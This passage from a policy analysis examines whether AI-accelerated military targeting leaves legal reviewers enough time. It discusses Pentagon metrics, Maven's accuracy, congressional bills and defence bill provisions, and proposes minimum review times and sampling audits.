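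Several practitioners went further than Pede, telling Tollast and colleagues that they doubted the need for such rigorous safeguards, often because the enemy would not feel bound by them. Article 51 of the Protocol rules out that reason, stating that one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians.

### Who gets the time that machines save?

Faster machines could also make review deeper by doing the routine work and leaving people more time to verify. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, accepts that armies can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, but wants them to redesign it and use the same technology to improve it. He also notes that in British practice a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a separate policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. A faster legality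 check would not settle whether the strike was wise.

Suppose analysts take an hour to prepare a target, spending 50 minutes gathering data and ten analysing it, and one lawyer reviews everything they produce. Software then cuts the gathering to five minutes. The commander could use the saved time in three ways.

| Choice | Targets an hour | Analysis of each | Legal review of each |
|---|---|---|---|
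| Before the software | 1 | 10 minutes | Up to 60 minutes |
| All the saved time goes to care | 1 | 55 minutes | Up to 60 minutes |
| The time is shared | 2 | 25 minutes | Up to 30 minutes |
| All the saved time goes to more targets | 4 | 10 minutes | Up to 15 minutes |

In the last row, the analysts are as careful as before and nobody has told the lawyer to hurry, but the lawyer has only a quarter as much time for each target. Adding three more lawyers would restore the original review time per target.

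The command's choice of metrics will influence which row it ends up in. Hegseth's memo requires monthly reports on how quickly the main AI projects deploy and how long their operational cycles take. It also bases future funding mainly on how much people use an AI system and what it does for the mission. It doesn't require a comparable figure for mistakes that reviewers caught. Tollast and colleagues report that British planners have discussed setting a goal for the number of targets in a given time. Officers who have to report those numbers will find it easier to justify adding a target than spending more time on an earlier one.

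The supply of weapons also affects how an army uses the time it saves. An army with only 100 missiles left gains little from finding its thousandth target, so it has a reason to spend that time choosing the best 100. Cheap drones weaken this incentive because the army can strike far more of the targets it finds.

The slides for the Digital Targeting Web also state that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues reply that safeguards slow a process down because they add steps. That is generally right, but a check that runs while an aircraft is on its way adds no delay, and one that rejects a bad target early can save a wasted flight. The word "must" is the problem, because the correct answer is sometimes to wait for another look, and a legal check designed never to slow anything down could not produce that answer.

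How carefully a target needs to be reviewed also depends on how accurate the software is. Just Security describes early tests in which Maven identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In snow, Maven was correct 30% of the time. Current versions may be much better. But if software finds targets faster and makes more mistakes, reviewers need more time for each target than before.

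### What Congress has asked for

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that on 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. They were probably speaking at the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The commission is a bipartisan House body that cannot pass legislation itself, so the warning did not lead directly to a rule.

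Senators had already introduced six bills in May and June. Just Security finds that the legislation does not deal with the pace and scale of operations, and none of the provisions it describes sets a minimum time for review.

| Bill and sponsors | What it would ask of the people involved | What it would ask for in records |
|---|---|---|
| HALO Act (Schiff) | Operators assess whether AI outputs comply with US and international law | A store of incidents and system failures |
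| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Staff send uncertain or unusual outputs for further human review | Documentation and audits of high-consequence uses |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act (Kelly) | Commanders or operators understand the context in which a weapon works | Records of targeting decisions |
| RAIDA Act (Coons and Reed) | Officials sort AI systems by how much human judgment they need | Monitoring after a system enters service |
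| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Human judgment before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with a waiver | Evidence, for a waiver, that the system errs no more often than trained people |
| WARP Act (Kelly and Cotton) | The Pentagon studies how AI affects people's skills and performance | No targeting records described |

Schiff's requirement comes closest to a legal review, but an operator could meet it in 20 seconds unless the Pentagon's own rules required more. Gillibrand's requirement would help with approval by exception, as long as the software can detect its own uncertainty.

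The annual defence bill is a more likely route into law. The Senate version would require commanders or operators to be able to supervise and stop an AI-enabled use of force, train staff to question the software's output, and create a store of reported failures. The House version would make the Pentagon revise Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, to cover AI that recommends or materially influences decisions to use force. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* said this would be a "big change". The revised policy would also require audit and traceability, and could cover a legality check. These provisions may change before the two chambers settle on a common text, usually in December or January.

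The Trump administration has separately updated the same directive. Senator Ruben Gallego argued in June that the update would increase the risk to civilians and demanded that Hegseth explain how it would protect Americans from autonomous weapons, as Small Wars Journal (2026) reports.

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills, with waivers for commanders and exclusions for some urgent defensive uses. At a normal reading speed, a person can read about 20 words in five seconds. That might be enough time to stop an obvious mistake, but it is far too short for a legal review. The requirement also would not apply when a person orders the strike on software's advice.

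A longer minimum review time for every strike would be a blunt rule, since waiting fifteen minutes would be pointless for a tank in an empty field and impossible when troops are under fire. A better rule might set a minimum only for fixed targets in populated areas, where a short wait usually does little harm, and let a named commander record why an exception was necessary.

In *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*, NOTUS found that leaders of the House committee responsible for defense did not know how the military was using AI in Iran. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn's *Questions for Congress* (2026) set out questions for officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

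For legal review, the most useful figures would be the number of lawyers on duty, the minutes they spent on each target, the share of targets vetted earlier and how often the lawyers objected. Objections could fall because the targets had improved or because the lawyers had stopped finding problems. To find out which, the Pentagon could have other lawyers review a random sample again without a deadline, using only the information available at the time. If they examined 200 of 3,000 approved strikes and found six that should not have gone ahead, the quick reviews had probably missed around 90. The records that Kelly's bill would preserve could make such a test possible, provided they included the evidence each reviewer saw and when they saw it.
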